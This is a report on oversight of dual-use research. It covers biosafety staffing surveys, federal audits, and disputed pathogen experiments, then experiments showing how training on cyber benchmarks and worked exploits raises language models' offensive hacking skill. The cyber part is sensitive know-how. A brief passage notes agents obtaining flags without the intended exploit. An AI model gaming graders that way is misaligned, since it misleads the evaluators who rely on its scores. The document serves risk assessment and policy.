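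Many institutions also have very few biosafety and biosecurity practitioners. Of the 392 respondents who knew how many their institution had, 168 (43%) reported two or fewer, including 19 who reported none.

Team size was related to whether an institution reviewed experiments outside the 15 agents and seven effects that the policy requires it to cover. Among respondents from institutions with one practitioner, 20% said theirs did, compared with 45% for teams of two, 49% for three, 66% for four and 56% for five or more. The article's text describes the 66% as "10 out of 50", but that is 20%, the correct figure for one-person teams. The 66% in the table fits 23 out of 35.

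Gillum and colleagues conclude that four is the best team size, but the survey does not really support this. With 35 respondents from teams of four and 94 from larger ones, a gap of nine percentage points could easily be chance. The contrast between one person and several is more convincing, though staffing alone may not explain it. Institutions with bigger teams do more high-risk research, so they have more reason to look at extra projects. Only 14% of respondents from one-person teams said their workplace conducted research covered by the policy, compared with 56% from teams of five or more. The survey also measured only whether institutions looked at extra projects, not how well they judged them.

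For-profit organisations were less likely to do this voluntary review (27%) than public institutions (46%) or private non-profits (52%). Only 44 respondents came from for-profit organisations, but the difference matters for any scheme that depends on companies choosing to review their own cyber benchmarks.

Academic respondents also gave low ratings to financial support for dual-use oversight (2.13 on a scale from 1, poor, to 5, excellent) and for oversight of enhanced pandemic pathogens (1.83). They gave a higher rating, 2.87, to financial support for the select agent programme, a set of legally binding controls on holding and transferring dangerous pathogens and toxins. Institutions may find money more readily when the law requires it. Respondents as a whole gave the dual-use policy 2.80 out of 5 for reducing risk, a little below "moderately effective".

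Survey respondents from at least 49 institutions also said their workplace did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens, but only three institutions had sent such work to the Department of Health and Human Services for review. The researchers could not explain the discrepancy. Respondents may have read the definition more broadly than the department did, most of the work may not have received federal money, or the department may have been missing most of the research it should have reviewed.

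### What practitioners made of the rules

Confusion about definitions was a main theme of a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024, seven months before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. For *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025), Gillum, Knight and Vogel invited 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers from universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories. The participants talked in two large sessions and 16 small groups, and Gillum's team analysed more than 200,000 words of transcripts.

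Participants could not tell exactly what the policy covered. One asked about the phrase "directly misapplied", "How on earth are you defining 'directly'?" Another noted that laboratories on their campus changed the host range of ordinary organisms "all the time", so a literal reading would cover much routine work on *E. coli*. One person suggested copying intelligence analysts, who attach defined levels of confidence to words such as "likely". Participants wanted the certainty of a list of agents, but worried that researchers would treat anything missing from it as safe.

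The policy told institutions to write risk mitigation plans but did not make clear what a good one contained. Participants did not know whether a plan should change the organism, restrict publication or stop the work, or who would judge whether it was adequate. "You can write a document that has the word plan in it," one said. They also had questions about inspections, including who would carry them out and how often. One participant had asked the White House for promised guidance on a related policy about synthetic DNA orders. Officials replied that there would be none and asked to hear what the institution ended up doing.

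Participants also objected that the government had added duties without funding them. One person had about 200 existing protocols and did not know whether to review them all again. At another institution, the biosafety committee had stopped preparing until the funding agencies explained what they wanted. Waiting saved the committee work because of what happened to the policy the following May.

Most participants supported the policy's aim, but many doubted that it would make research safer. Some expected it to add little but paperwork. One predicted that investigators would become "wordsmiths" who described their experiments in ways that avoided review. This would be a serious problem for an attestation system, which begins with the investigator's own description of the project.

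Gillum and colleagues chose the participants and did not count how many held each view, so the workshop is better evidence of what kinds of problem arise than of how common they are. It also concerned a policy that nobody had yet tried to put into practice. But the July 2026 policy relies on terms such as "non-trivial likelihood" and "significant negative societal consequences", and the same people might well ask the same questions about them.

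Even clear rules may go unenforced against eminent scientists. In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022) use data from safety inspections of research laboratories to argue that higher-status principal investigators tend not to respond to inspectors' findings, so violations persist. Their study covered environmental, health and safety rules in general. The problem might well be worse in dual-use review, where the committee must question whether a successful scientist's project should go ahead as planned and cannot point to a violation as obvious as a blocked fire exit.

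Biosafety staff described a related problem at a meeting at Arizona State University in March 2026. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) reports that they may soften, delay or withhold a concern because raising it can reduce their influence or damage their relationships within the institution. The participants also said that institutions tend to choose the option that is easiest to defend to an outside reviewer, which can mean adding controls that do little for safety. Gillum and Vogel want biosafety professionals to have more authority, including the power to halt work, more money and better training. Members of the profession would naturally like these recommendations, but the weaknesses the paper describes are consistent with the survey's findings on staffing and funding.

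Silence of this kind would also make the panel calculation too optimistic. If half of the reviewers who wanted to stop the insect project kept quiet, the chance that no one on a five-person panel called for stopping it would rise from 24% to 51%. Greene and colleagues recommend that members form their views in private and then each share them in full before the discussion begins, which makes it harder for a confident or senior member to dominate.

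## Review records, audits and disputed experiments

Experts in the iGEM experiment disagreed widely about what share of synthetic biology could be of concern, but even their lowest estimate was 3%. Organisations that screen real work usually report a much smaller share. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures from journals and funders for roughly the first ten years of dual-use review. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, give a later count from Germany, where ethics committees advise on security-relevant research in every field. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the most recent American figures in *High Risk Research* (2026).

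| Who screened the work | What they screened | Cases picked out | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology (ASM) journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Extra security review | Rappert |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | No rejections for this reason | Rappert |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Grant applications | 3 | No overall concern | Rappert |
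| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2 | No funding, on scientific merit | Rappert |
| NIH, early 2012 | 785 projects on high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 | Label of "research of concern" | Rappert |
| German ethics committees, 2016 to 2023 | Research in all fields | At least 124 | 9 outright negative votes | Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert |
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) panel, 2018 to July 2025 | Projects that NIH referred | 4 | 3 modified, 1 without funding | GAO |

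The ASM journals sent about one manuscript in 5,300 for extra review, and Nature's publisher flagged about one in 2,600. NIH's rate was higher because it counted only projects with dangerous agents, but it still labelled only 10 of 785 (1.3%) as research of concern. All 10 were among the 381 projects it funded at other institutions, rather than the 404 in its own laboratories. Germany's committees, of which there are at least 122, each considered an average of about one case in eight years.

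*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the ASM journals' screening system. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and listed agents, and a person also checks it against a set of questions. Flagged papers go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. As of February 2023, the journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns.

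David Resnik and colleagues at a US environmental health institute contacted 400 life-science journals for a survey, and 155 replied, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. Of those, only 7.7% had a written policy for dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use".

### Little danger or little detection

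The counts may be low because very little research is dangerous enough to worry about, or because reviewers are missing most of the research that is.

There is some weak evidence for the more comforting explanation, that reviewers miss little. The director of the NIH institute that funds most biodefence research reportedly said that, in recent decades, NIH had never judged in retrospect that it should not have funded or published a project. In the literature it reviewed for its 2026 report, GAO found no illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. One of the eight experts it interviewed disagreed, and blamed such research for COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". The evidence is weak because an agency that rarely re-examines its decisions will find few mistakes, and anyone who misused a published method would have good reason to hide it.

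Rappert leans towards the other explanation. After 2001 the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research, much of it on the kind most likely to raise concern, yet reviewers flagged hardly any of it. He thinks much of this comes from how they assess projects. They usually consider one experiment or manuscript at a time, and because science is cumulative, someone can nearly always argue that earlier papers had already revealed the dangerous part. They also tend to focus on the newest and most sophisticated work, which few others could copy, so the danger seems remote. Older methods may be a bigger problem once many people can use them, but nobody submits those for review.

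Reviewers also demand more evidence of risk than of benefit. To show that a paper is dangerous, they have to imagine an unknown person using it at an unknown time to build an unspecified weapon, then estimate how well existing defences would work. But they generally assume that research will be beneficial. Rappert argues that reviewers are therefore very unlikely ever to find that the risks outweigh the benefits.

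He also points to signs that scientists worry more than the official counts suggest. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research because of concerns about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and people who worry about misuse were probably more likely to answer. In 2013, researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin consulted federal agencies, then left its genetic sequence out of their paper because no treatment existed.

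These examples suggest that the rules may also work by changing projects before anyone counts them. Scientists may drop risky experiments or redesign them to avoid a review. If the internal committee at NIH's infectious-disease institute thinks a proposal needs review by the HHS panel, the researcher can remove the relevant part instead. A low number of referrals could therefore mean that the policy is working, that scientists are abandoning useful experiments, or both.

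Independent reviewers could reread a random sample of the work that the original reviewers had cleared, but the sample would have to be very large. If they read 1,000 manuscripts and found none of concern, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, by the standard rule that finding none in *n* cases leaves an upper limit of about 3/*n*. Among the 74,000 submissions to Nature's publisher, that rate would mean 222 missed manuscripts, eight times as many as the publisher flagged. The reviewers would have to read about 7,900 manuscripts and find none of concern to be reasonably confident that the publisher had missed fewer than it flagged.

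Journals with two screening methods could use the overlap between them to estimate, with less work, how many manuscripts of concern both miss. Suppose software finds 30 manuscripts that editors later agree are of concern, human readers find 20, and 15 are on both lists. The software has caught 15 of the readers' 20, or 75%. If the two methods work independently, the software's 30 manuscripts are also about 75% of all those of concern, so the total is about 40. Together the two methods found 35, so they missed about five. If only five manuscripts were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 120, with 75 missed. The true totals could be higher, because software and human readers may overlook the same subtle cases.

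An agency could also test reviewers directly by planting invented proposals with known hazards. For real proposals, the random audits in the July 2026 policy may provide the best evidence yet, but they will help outsiders only if the federal board publishes its findings. All these methods require some agreement about what counts as a missed hazard, and reviewers may not agree.

### Bird flu that spread between ferrets

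In late 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Both groups had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for human flu. HHS had helped fund the experiments, but the security dispute began only after the groups had finished them and written up the results.

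The NSABB reviewed the manuscripts and recommended publishing them without certain details. Forty flu researchers then began a voluntary moratorium that lasted about a year. In February 2012 a WHO meeting, which heard additional non-public information, favoured full publication once the organisers had dealt with public communication. The NSABB met again in late March and reversed its position, voting 12 to 6 on one of the papers. It said new information had made immediate misuse look less likely and the public health benefits greater.

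Some members were not convinced. In a leaked letter to NIH, one complained that the process had been "more about how to get us out of this difficult situation" than a robust analysis of risks and benefits. Michael Osterholm and David Relman, who had served on the board, argued that the danger of a catastrophic pandemic justified censoring Fouchier's work.

More than a decade later, scientists still disagree about the practical value of such experiments. Supporters say the ferret studies showed which mutations might let bird flu spread more easily among people. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. The board may therefore have been right to allow publication, but it should not have had to decide so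 late.

By that stage few practical options remained. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that, under a 1985 presidential directive, the government could either leave fundamental research open or classify it. Classifying the bird-flu papers was unrealistic because the groups had not worked in secret. Since then, editors have nearly always published similar papers in full, often after asking for more detail about safety precautions. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists four controversial cases, involving the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, H5N1, another bird-flu virus called H7N1, and synthetic horsepox. Editors or outside advisers decided in favour of publication in all four.

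The 1918 flu papers of 2005 also followed a long series of funded and published studies, so reviewers could have asked years earlier whether the government should support that line of research. Rappert thinks this is a better question than whether to publish the final experiment. Funders choose between research programmes all the time, so declining to support one would not require censorship.

The ferret papers led to earlier review. The first federal policy on dual-use research of concern came out in March 2012, during the dispute. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, which affected 21 projects. The 2017 guidance replaced the pause with review by the HHS panel. In *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the Congressional Research Service listed stronger options for Congress, such as federal review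 of manuscripts and licences for researchers, but warned that they might reduce the amount and quality of research.

### The 2023 audit of federal review

The new panel was supposed to catch the riskiest projects before they received federal money. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the panel had reviewed only three proposals since 2017, all on influenza. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres, had referred all three.

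Two of the proposals were for bird-flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and that the 2014 pause had affected. The panel approved both in 2018. It found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

The panel relied on the funding agency to refer proposals to it. The agency referred a proposal only if it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. HHS had not defined "reasonably anticipated", and one expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". GAO concluded that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

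HHS officials and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that the wording was open to interpretation. NIH officials told GAO that the criteria were clear and adequate. But NIAID had written its own staff guidance, which advised referring a proposal if in doubt, and GAO reasonably took this as a sign that the official wording was not enough.

In 2024 testimony to the Senate, Gerald Parker, a former commander of the US Army's infectious-disease research institute, explained the low number of referrals by pointing out that the 2017 policy came without detailed guidelines, deadlines or money to carry it out (Parker, 2024, *Statement for the Record*). HHS was also the only department to set up such a process, although the White House had addressed its guidance to all federal funders of this research. If Parker is right, officials could have missed cases without trying to protect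 anyone's project.

GAO could not tell whether the panel had the right expertise because HHS would not disclose who was on it. The chair said secrecy protected members' privacy and the integrity of the process, and officials added that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. This concern is legitimate, but GAO pointed out that HHS could describe members' qualifications without naming them. HHS also kept details of its assessments confidential to protect researchers' intellectual property and allow frank discussion.

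GAO recommended that HHS define the referral standard and publish more about the process. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not done either by December 2025. Fera (2023), in *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*, noted that the department's inspector general had also called for better NIH oversight of such research.

### Mpox and the Boston coronavirus

A project can go through review and still surprise almost everyone outside the institution. In 2022 Bernard Moss, a veteran NIAID virologist, told *Science* about a possible mpox experiment that would insert parts of a deadlier strain into one that spread more easily. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee then began asking HHS and NIH about it.

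In April 2023 HHS said that there had been no formal proposal and that NIAID had no plan to proceed, according to STAT. The first claim was wrong, because NIH's biosafety committee had approved the proposal on 30 June 2015. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported the approval after investigators confirmed the date in March 2024. Axios (2024) also reported that HHS admitted the approval after repeated denials.

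An interim report by the committee's Republican staff accused the agencies of having "repeatedly obstructed and misled the Committee", as quoted in The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. NIAID replied that nobody had ever done the experiment, according to *Fauci’s institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the agency. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024), Republican leaders still demanded more records and interviews by 8 August and threatened a subpoena.

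The staff report was partisan, but the approval matters whatever the investigators' motives. A committee reviewed the proposal for biosafety, but the dual-use rules of the time did not clearly require anyone to ask about misuse. Mpox was not one of the 15 agents in the 2014 policy, and the funding pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS. The deadlier type of mpox was already on the government's longer list of select agents, all of which the 2024 policy would have covered. If NIAID is right that the experiment never took place, the approval exposed nobody to a new virus, but Congress had no public record it could use to check what HHS said.

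In October 2022, a dispute arose over whether NIAID, a federal funder, should have known about an experiment at Boston University. Researchers there had posted a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus that combined the Omicron variant's spike protein with the rest of an early pandemic strain. The hybrid killed 80% of infected laboratory mice, compared with 100% for the early strain and none for Omicron. NIAID officials complained that they had learned of the work from the news. The university replied that its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiment, that NIH grants had not directly paid for it, and that the hybrid was less dangerous than the early strain.

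The researchers had therefore made a virus more lethal than Omicron but less lethal than the early strain. The federal definition covered pathogens that someone had "enhanced", but did not make clear which strain to compare them with. The government had put certain coronavirus hybrids on the select agent list in November 2021, but only those that added virulence genes from the 2003 SARS virus. Officials had written these rules with other experiments in mind, and neither clearly covered the Boston hybrid, which combined two variants of the COVID-19 virus.

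### Weaknesses in detection and disclosure

The National Academies concluded in 2017 that intervening early is more appropriate, and probably more effective, than waiting until publication. The counts are consistent with this. The ASM journals and Nature's publisher flagged 31 manuscripts between them and rejected none over security. NIH referred four projects to the HHS panel, and all four were either changed or not funded. The comparison is imperfect because the panel sees only the most worrying proposals, while journals see every submission. Cases that reviewers resolve at the start also rarely become famous, so the well-known disputes make late detection look more common than it is. Still, funders have far more options before an experiment than editors have afterwards. The same should be true of benchmarks. Builders can still change the tasks at the proposal stage, but by the time they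 write the paper, they may already have working exploits and a grader.

There is less direct evidence about self-identification. The rules depend on researchers recognising that their own work might be dangerous, but the National Academies found that most life scientists knew little about biosecurity. Researchers also have an interest in avoiding delay. A group at the University of Maryland therefore proposed independent reviews by people with scientific and security expertise. But nobody has measured how often researchers wrongly decide that their work is harmless.

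Funding agencies have a conflict of interest too. At NIAID, the programme officer who handles a proposal looks for signs that it needs higher review, and an institute committee then decides whether to refer it. Both belong to the organisation that wants to fund the work. The HHS panel is outside NIAID, but it cannot demand to see a proposal, and the agency can ignore its advice. White House guidance had recommended giving the review to an office that did not report to the head of the agency component funding the research. GAO did not find that bias had affected any decision or that NIAID had hidden proposals to protect its grants, and independence was not one of the two shortcomings it listed in 2023.

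The evidence of secrecy is much stronger. HHS agencies collect many of the figures that would help outsiders judge the system, including the outcomes of dual-use reviews and the precautions that followed. They send this information to the White House but do not publish it, GAO found in its 2026 report. NIH, for example, told the auditors that it had supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents in the dual-use policy. The Food and Drug Administration said it did not publish its figures because nobody required it to. Officials at CDC and at the HHS office that runs the panel supported releasing totals.

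HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to publish more, but promised to be open about its reviews once the replacement policy was in place. Since June 2025, NIH has expected the institutions it funds to post the minutes of their local biosafety committee meetings, and it now publishes the committees' membership lists. A similar rule in 2015 might have given Congress a quick answer about the mpox proposal, although a public record could also draw attention to experiments that someone might want to copy.

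### Stopping too much

An oversight system can both miss dangerous projects and obstruct harmless ones. The National Academies reported in 2017 that federal policy did not cover all the worrying work in fields such as synthetic biology and computational modelling, and that it might restrict research on some listed pathogens more than security required.

A longer list of select agents is not always better. HHS left the COVID-19 virus off the list, and its officials told the 2023 auditors that adding it would impose inspections and extra reporting on the clinics and laboratories trying to diagnose and treat patients. By law, HHS could lift those requirements for at most 60 days in a public health emergency. Leaving the virus off the list kept testing simple, but it also meant the programme's controls did not cover risky experiments with the virus.

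In June 2025, a month after the White House order, NIH suspended funding for projects it considered dangerous gain-of-function research, many of them reportedly on tuberculosis. A standard way to learn how a tuberculosis drug works is to expose the bacteria to it and study the mutants that survive. This deliberately creates drug-resistant bacteria, so it resembles one of the seven effects in the 2014 policy. But resistance already occurs in patients, and doctors need to understand it. A reviewer who considers only the effect, and not how much the experiment adds to what nature and other laboratories have already produced, could easily stop useful work.

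Universities also had to screen proposals that had not yet reached NIH. The University of Southern California, in its *Notice*, told researchers to work with its biosafety staff to determine whether a planned grant application involved dangerous gain-of-function research and, if it did, not to submit it without major revisions. This was a sensible response to the rules, but some proposals would never have reached the agency as a result, so a count of suspended grants understates the order's effect.

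The suspensions could also last a long time, since NIH's July 2026 notice kept flagged projects on hold until the new system was ready. A project that stopped in June 2025 and was still waiting in early December 2026 would have lost about 18 months. A delay that long could end the project of a doctoral student or a researcher on a short contract, even if the board eventually approved it.

The ASM objected to the new policy soon after its release. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it said the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" whose loss would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to raise standards abroad but wanted the United States to invest in safer facilities and training instead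 of risking a ban on useful work. The ASM represents many of the affected scientists, so its opposition is not surprising, but its concern about broad definitions resembles what GAO found in 2023. Unclear wording can lead officials to overlook dangerous projects or stop harmless ones.

HHS supports the policy, which states that it does not ban the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. That assurance should help a company testing a finished vaccine more than a laboratory studying how tuberculosis becomes resistant, whose results might contribute to a new drug many years later.

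## Experiments on whether benchmarks raise offensive skill

Reviewers of a benchmark could measure part of its risk, whereas reviewers of a flu experiment have to imagine what somebody might do with the results. The benchmark's reviewers could train a model on the tasks, or give it the attack material, and test how much it improves on tasks it has not seen before. Several research groups have run experiments like this since mid-2025, usually to build better models rather than out of concern about publishing.

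The results suggest that most of the gain in offensive skill comes from executable tasks combined with a reliable grader. Complete or nearly complete exploits also help, but less when the model could already write them itself. Leaderboards may matter too, but there is hardly any direct evidence about their effect.

### Training on executable tasks

In most of these experiments, a capable model attempts each task many times, and researchers train a model to imitate the attempts that the grader accepts. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues did this in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), using 658 capture-the-flag puzzles from a public teaching archive. Two models solved 274 of the puzzles between them, and 486 of their successful attempts became the training data. After training, the open model Qwen3-32B solved 31.9% of 323 puzzles from three other benchmarks,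 up from 22.0%. About half of the 32-puzzle gain came from a contest for high-school students. The score rose almost linearly with the number of attempts used for training, so more data would probably have helped.

In *Cyber-Zero*, the same team (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got a slightly larger gain without running any puzzles. They collected 6,188 solutions that contestants had posted online. One model read a solution and simulated the computer a contestant would have used, while another tried to solve the puzzle on it without seeing the solution. Training on these attempts raised Qwen3-32B's score from 22.0% to 33.4%. But it took 9,464 of them, nearly 20 times as many attempts as CTF-Dojo used, which gives a rough idea of how much effort a working sandbox saves.

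Contest puzzles differ from real software, so other groups used flaws in real programs. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. For each one, an agent receives the source code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input *x* that triggers it. The grader then applies a simple rule:

score(*x*) = 1 if *x* crashes the flawed version but not the repaired version, and 0 otherwise

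This rule needs no human judgement, so it can select training data as easily as it can score a test. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of check to collect successful attempts to exploit flaws from public bug records. Training Qwen 3.5, another open model, on these attempts nearly doubled its CyberGym score.

In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) trained on CyberGym itself, using 260 tasks for training and 200 others for testing. They trained a smaller model, called a planner, to write a short strategy for each task, and did not train the model that carries out the work. One pass through the training tasks took 4,160 attempts by GPT-5.4 mini. Du and colleagues estimate that 1,600 such attempts cost about $550, so a pass would cost roughly $1,400, plus the cost of updating the planner.

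The table also includes three other experiments. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) used generated cryptography puzzles. *CyberForge*, by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), and *CVE-Factory* (2026) trained models to repair flaws. Repair is defensive work that requires some of the same understanding of a flaw as an attack does, but a model that improves at repair has not necessarily improved at attack.

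| Source | Model | Training material | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | 486 successful attempts | 323 other puzzles | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | 9,464 simulated attempts | The same 323 puzzles | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* | Language-model agent | Generated cryptography puzzles | Puzzles of six kinds, eight tries each | 10% | 18% |
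| Yang and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 | Successful attempts at publicly recorded flaws | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Planner guiding GPT-5.4 mini | 260 CyberGym tasks | 200 other CyberGym tasks | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Du and colleagues | Same planner guiding GPT-5.5 | Same 260 tasks | Same 200 tasks | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Same planner guiding GLM 5.1 | Same 260 tasks | Same 200 tasks | 58.5% | 71.0% |
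| Lbath and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Successful repairs of planted flaws | 150 repair tasks | 58.0% | 72.7% |
| *CVE-Factory* | Qwen3-32B | About 4,000 attempts at repair tasks | LiveCVEBench, a repair benchmark | 5.3% | 35.8% |

Gains were often smaller on tests that were less like the training tasks. The model trained on cryptography puzzles went from about 10% to 90% on puzzles of the same type, but only from 10% to 18% on a mixture of six types. Lbath and colleagues trained models on flaws in C and C++ programs. Their largest model gained 14.7 percentage points on repairs in those languages and 2.6 points on repairs in Python, JavaScript and Go. The skill transferred better in *CVE-Factory*, where a model trained only on Python, JavaScript and Go repaired six flaws in C programs, after previously repairing none.

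Yang and colleagues report the largest gain in offensive skill, 28.5 points, but it is also the least certain. Some of the software flaws they used for training came from the two public collections that supplied CyberGym, and they do not describe removing the flaws that CyberGym tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from memorization. Zhuo and colleagues did remove overlapping puzzles in both experiments. Du and colleagues kept their training and test tasks apart, but the 1,507 tasks come from only 188 projects, so the two sets may well include flaws in the same programs.

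Part of each gain could also come from learning to use the harness. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues tried a small model that another team had trained for software engineering. It solved nothing at first because it could not follow the instructions properly, but after the *Cyber-Zero* training it solved 46.2% of the high-school puzzles. Much of that gain must come from following instructions better rather than hacking better. Learning the harness is less likely to explain the planner's gains, because Du and colleagues trained it with GPT-5.4 mini in OpenAI's Codex harness and it still helped GLM 5.1, a model from a different company, in Anthropic's Claude Code.

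Most of these models were well behind the best ones available. A developer with a much stronger model might gain less, because that model would already solve most of the tasks. GPT-5.5 gained 12 points from the planner, slightly less than the 15 points gained by the weaker GPT-5.4 mini, but still a lot for a model that began at 72.5%. An attacker with an open model has more room to improve and may not need much equipment. Yang and colleagues trained on 256 GPUs, but Lbath and colleagues adapted each of their models on a single GPU.

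### The grader and the tools that make tasks

Some of the trained models outscored their teachers, the models whose attempts they learned from, so the benchmark deserves more of the credit than if they had only copied a stronger model. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, the two teachers scored 30.3% and 24.5% on the test puzzles, and the model trained on their successful attempts scored 31.9%. Yang and colleagues' model scored 58.1% on CyberGym, compared with 43.3% for its teacher. A student can outscore its teacher because the grader discards the teacher's failures, so the student learns only from the better attempts.

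Lbath and colleagues tested this idea most directly by training Gemma 4 31B on its own successful repairs. Its score rose from 58.0% to 64.7%, a gain of only ten tasks out of 150, which could be chance. The same model gained more than twice as much from a stronger teacher. Still, one would expect some gain from self-training if the grader itself supplies part of the uplift.

Features that make a benchmark more informative can also make it better for training. Du and colleagues found CyberGym's pass-or-fail score too sparse for reinforcement learning, because a model that always fails gets no information about which attempts came closest. They divided progress into eight milestones, from no meaningful progress to full reproduction of the flaw, and rewarded each one more than the last. The same milestones would also help an evaluator see how close a model is to a dangerous ability. Similarly,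 builders often vary the details of a task to stop models from memorising it. When Zhuo and colleagues did this in CTF-Dojo, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 puzzles over four rounds of attempts instead of 169, which gave them more successful attempts to train on.

A model trained on successful attempts may learn something other than the intended skill if the grader checks only the final flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises this concern about CTF-Dojo, which kept attempts as training data if they ended with the right flag, however the agent found it. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 used the intended flaw for only 120 of its 210 flags. Training on all 210 attempts would reward both the intended attacks and whatever the model did in the other 90.

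The software that produces the tasks may matter more than any particular set of them. Preparing a CTF-Dojo puzzle by hand can take an expert up to an hour, but CTF-Dojo's language-model tool does it in half a second on average. CyberForge can create tasks from real programs with no known flaw. It plants a flaw, checks that the program still passes its normal tests, and confirms that an attack input works only on the altered version. This produced 1,034 verified flaws in 80 projects, and the supply of tasks no longer depends on how quickly people find and report flaws.

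Tools that generate tasks reduce how much one more published set would add to offensive skill, since a competent group could make its own. A reviewer who examined only the tasks might also overlook the tool that generates them, which is the more productive part of the release. A benchmark of 200 ordinary puzzles may add little to what is already public, whereas a program that can turn any bug report into a graded exercise could supply training data for years.

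### Giving a model worked attack material

In the *CyberDualEval* study of November 2026, Saebo and colleagues tested the effect of worked attack material more directly. Their experts graded proofs of concept on the four-step Task Weaponization Score, which measures how much work remains before somebody could misuse the result. The study compared how often two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, succeeded in producing an exploit with and without a working proof of concept.

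| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Tasks | DeepSeek, without and with | MiMo, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that an attacker can reach the flaw | 12 | No comparable jump | No comparable jump |
| 2 | A limited effect under the attacker's control | 13 | No comparable jump | No comparable jump |
| 3 | A strong capability that still needs adapting | 24 | 14, then 17 | 11, then 18 |
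| 4 | The unauthorised result, or nearly so | 27 | 15, then 26 | 21, then 26 |

At level 4 the improvement is large but unsurprising, because the material already does what the model has to do, or would after a trivial change. MiMo, however, wrote 21 of the 27 exploits without help, so the proof of concept could add at most six, and it added five. A better model would have even less to gain. How much publishing an exploit helps an attacker therefore depends on which models the attacker can already use, and a reviewer's estimate could go out of date within months.

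The results at level 3 are less clear. DeepSeek gained three successes in 24 tasks, which could easily be chance, while MiMo gained seven. Saebo and colleagues ran each condition once, so nobody knows how much the counts would change on a second attempt. Both models used far fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, when they had a proof of concept at level 3 or 4. Worked material can therefore reduce the processing an attack requires, even when it does not make the attack possible.

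The lack of a jump at levels 1 and 2 is reassuring, but it does not prove that such material is safe. Both models failed to write a working exploit for nine of the level 1 tasks, with or without help. A model that could solve a quarter of tasks like these would still fail all nine about 8% of the time. These flaws may also have been too hard for the two models but not for a stronger one. GPT-5.5's 120 intended exploits in *ExploitGym* also started from inputs that only trigger a flaw, though that count does not show how much the inputs helped.

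The scale would be useful to a review committee only if its members applied it consistently. The three experts' ratings showed moderate agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of experts chose the same level only about half the time, but they were within one level of each other 86.8% of the time. They also usually agreed on whether a proof of concept belonged in the lower two levels or the upper two, which is the distinction that matters most for release. The experts could ask to see a language model's rating before giving their own, which may have increased their agreement.

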